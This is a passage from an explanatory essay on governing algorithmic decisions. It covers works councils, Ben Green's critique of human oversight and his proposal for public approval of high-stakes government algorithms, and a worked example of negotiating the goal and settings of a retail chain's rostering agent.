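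Collective control can also be slow. In a German case described by SHRM, an association for human-resources professionals, a branch's works council tried to stop the company from using headsets that the council thought could be used for monitoring. The dispute reached the Federal Labour Court, which ruled that the branch council wasn't the body responsible. A retail chain with one agent for 300 stores could have the same problem if the local councils and the central one both claimed the right to negotiate.

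Even a fast and well-informed council represents only current employees. It could approve the criteria for shortlisting a new store manager, but its members might prefer criteria that favour internal candidates. The 495 outside applicants whom the software leaves off the list have no say in the criteria.

### Outside approval

Lawmakers have often relied on a person to check the decisions of systems that could harm outsiders. Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for such oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that most of the evidence is against these policies. People tend to accept bad advice and reject good advice, explanations can make them trust wrong answers more, and training reduces these problems without removing them.

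It is also odd for a government to adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than staff do, then ask the same staff to spot the algorithm's errors. Green argues that judging someone else's prediction is harder than making one's own.

His second objection is that a human check can make a doubtful system look acceptable. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have given him the same sentence without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use it if it can't. He thinks the court should have asked whether the score was good enough to use at all.

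Green proposes requiring government agencies to justify a high-stakes algorithm before using it. An agency would first check whether the use should be banned outright, as he thinks police facial recognition should be. It would then consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, as in this simplified version of his scheme.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
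|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | mostly or only humans, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit | only humans |
| More trustworthy algorithm | mostly or only the algorithm | mostly or only humans, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency would have to test the two together, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with practitioners. The agency could go ahead only if the tests suggested that people could oversee the algorithm and that decisions would improve. It would also have to publish its case and get approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model for cities is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the city council's permission to use surveillance technology.

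Under Green's proposal, Detroit's police chief would have faced the right question before the arrest. The proposal would also suit systems like naviHealth's length-of-stay tool, where patients bear the harm, but Green designed it for governments. Applying it to private companies would require a regulator with the power to say no.

### Replies to Green

The evidence on human oversight is more mixed than Green's summary suggests. Zalando's better overrides made money, and a tenth of the bail judges did better than the algorithm. Green himself mentions that staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a child-welfare tool's errors. He also accepts that better designs might help, such as asking people for a preliminary decision before showing them the advice. These results weaken his claim that oversight fails. They also show that oversight clearly works better in some places than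 in others, which is a stronger reason to test it first.

A more serious problem is that public approval can make a doubtful system look acceptable. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines official documents about the Allegheny County tool, which scores families when someone reports possible mistreatment of a child. The county held meetings to get feedback from "key external stakeholders". The people named in its evaluation were agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. The documents don't record the county receiving, considering or rejecting concerns from affected families. A formal hearing could also leave out these families and give the tool more legitimacy than it deserves.

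Affected people may also stop taking part if they are consulted repeatedly and see no results, a problem *The Right to AI* (2025) calls "participation fatigue". It would help to require the agency to publish each objection next to the change it made or its reason for refusing.

Requiring outside approval for every change to a roster would be too slow, and a supplier might replace the model before the hearing. Green partly avoids these problems by limiting his proposal to high-stakes uses. An agency could also seek approval for a system's purpose, limits and tests, so that a new version would need another hearing only if it failed the tests or the agency wanted to use it for a different purpose.

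### Sharing the goal and delegating the settings

Employees and head office in the chain could likewise agree on the agent's goal and limits, and managers could run it day to day. The Works Constitution Act already has a similar division, in which the employer normally carries out what the two sides have agreed and the works council may not interfere in management on its own. The operations director would still answer for whether the agent followed the agreement.

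The council wouldn't have to understand the language model to negotiate over the goal. Suppose cashiers dislike working four Saturdays in a row, and the agent is comparing two safe rosters. Roster A costs $2,000 in wages and has five people working a fourth Saturday in a row. Roster B costs $2,060 and has only one. If the agent minimises wages, it recommends A. If the two sides agree to count each fourth Saturday as an extra $40, A comes to $2,200 and B to $2,100, so it recommends B. Any figure above $15 would also lead it to recommend B.

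But a daily setting can undo the agreement without changing the agreed goal. If the roster team tells the agent to hide any roster whose wages are more than 2% above the cheapest, the agent will discard roster B before applying the $40. An agreement should therefore cover every setting that removes options, and set a target for the result, such as no more than one person in ten working a fourth Saturday in a row. Managers could then change forecasts, screen layouts and other settings as long as the rosters met the target.

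Somebody also has to check how the rules work in practice. In research on scheduling software cited in *Balanced Workforce* (2026), Lynn and colleagues argue that legal compliance takes more than fixed rules in the software, and that workers, managers and regulators may experience the same system differently. For example, the agent might treat a Saturday on sick leave as a break and restart the count, which would technically meet the target but anger the cashier. She and her manager are most likely to notice, so they need a way to report the problem to both the roster team and the council.

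Delay is easier to manage if the two sides decide in advance which changes need new talks. An update from the supplier could go live once it passed the agreed tests on data from past Saturdays, with notice to the council. The existing rules on the $40, the minimum crew and the use of the override log would stay in force until both sides agreed to change them. For the shortlisting system, the chain would also need to consult someone who represents applicants, because the negotiators on both sides already have jobs.
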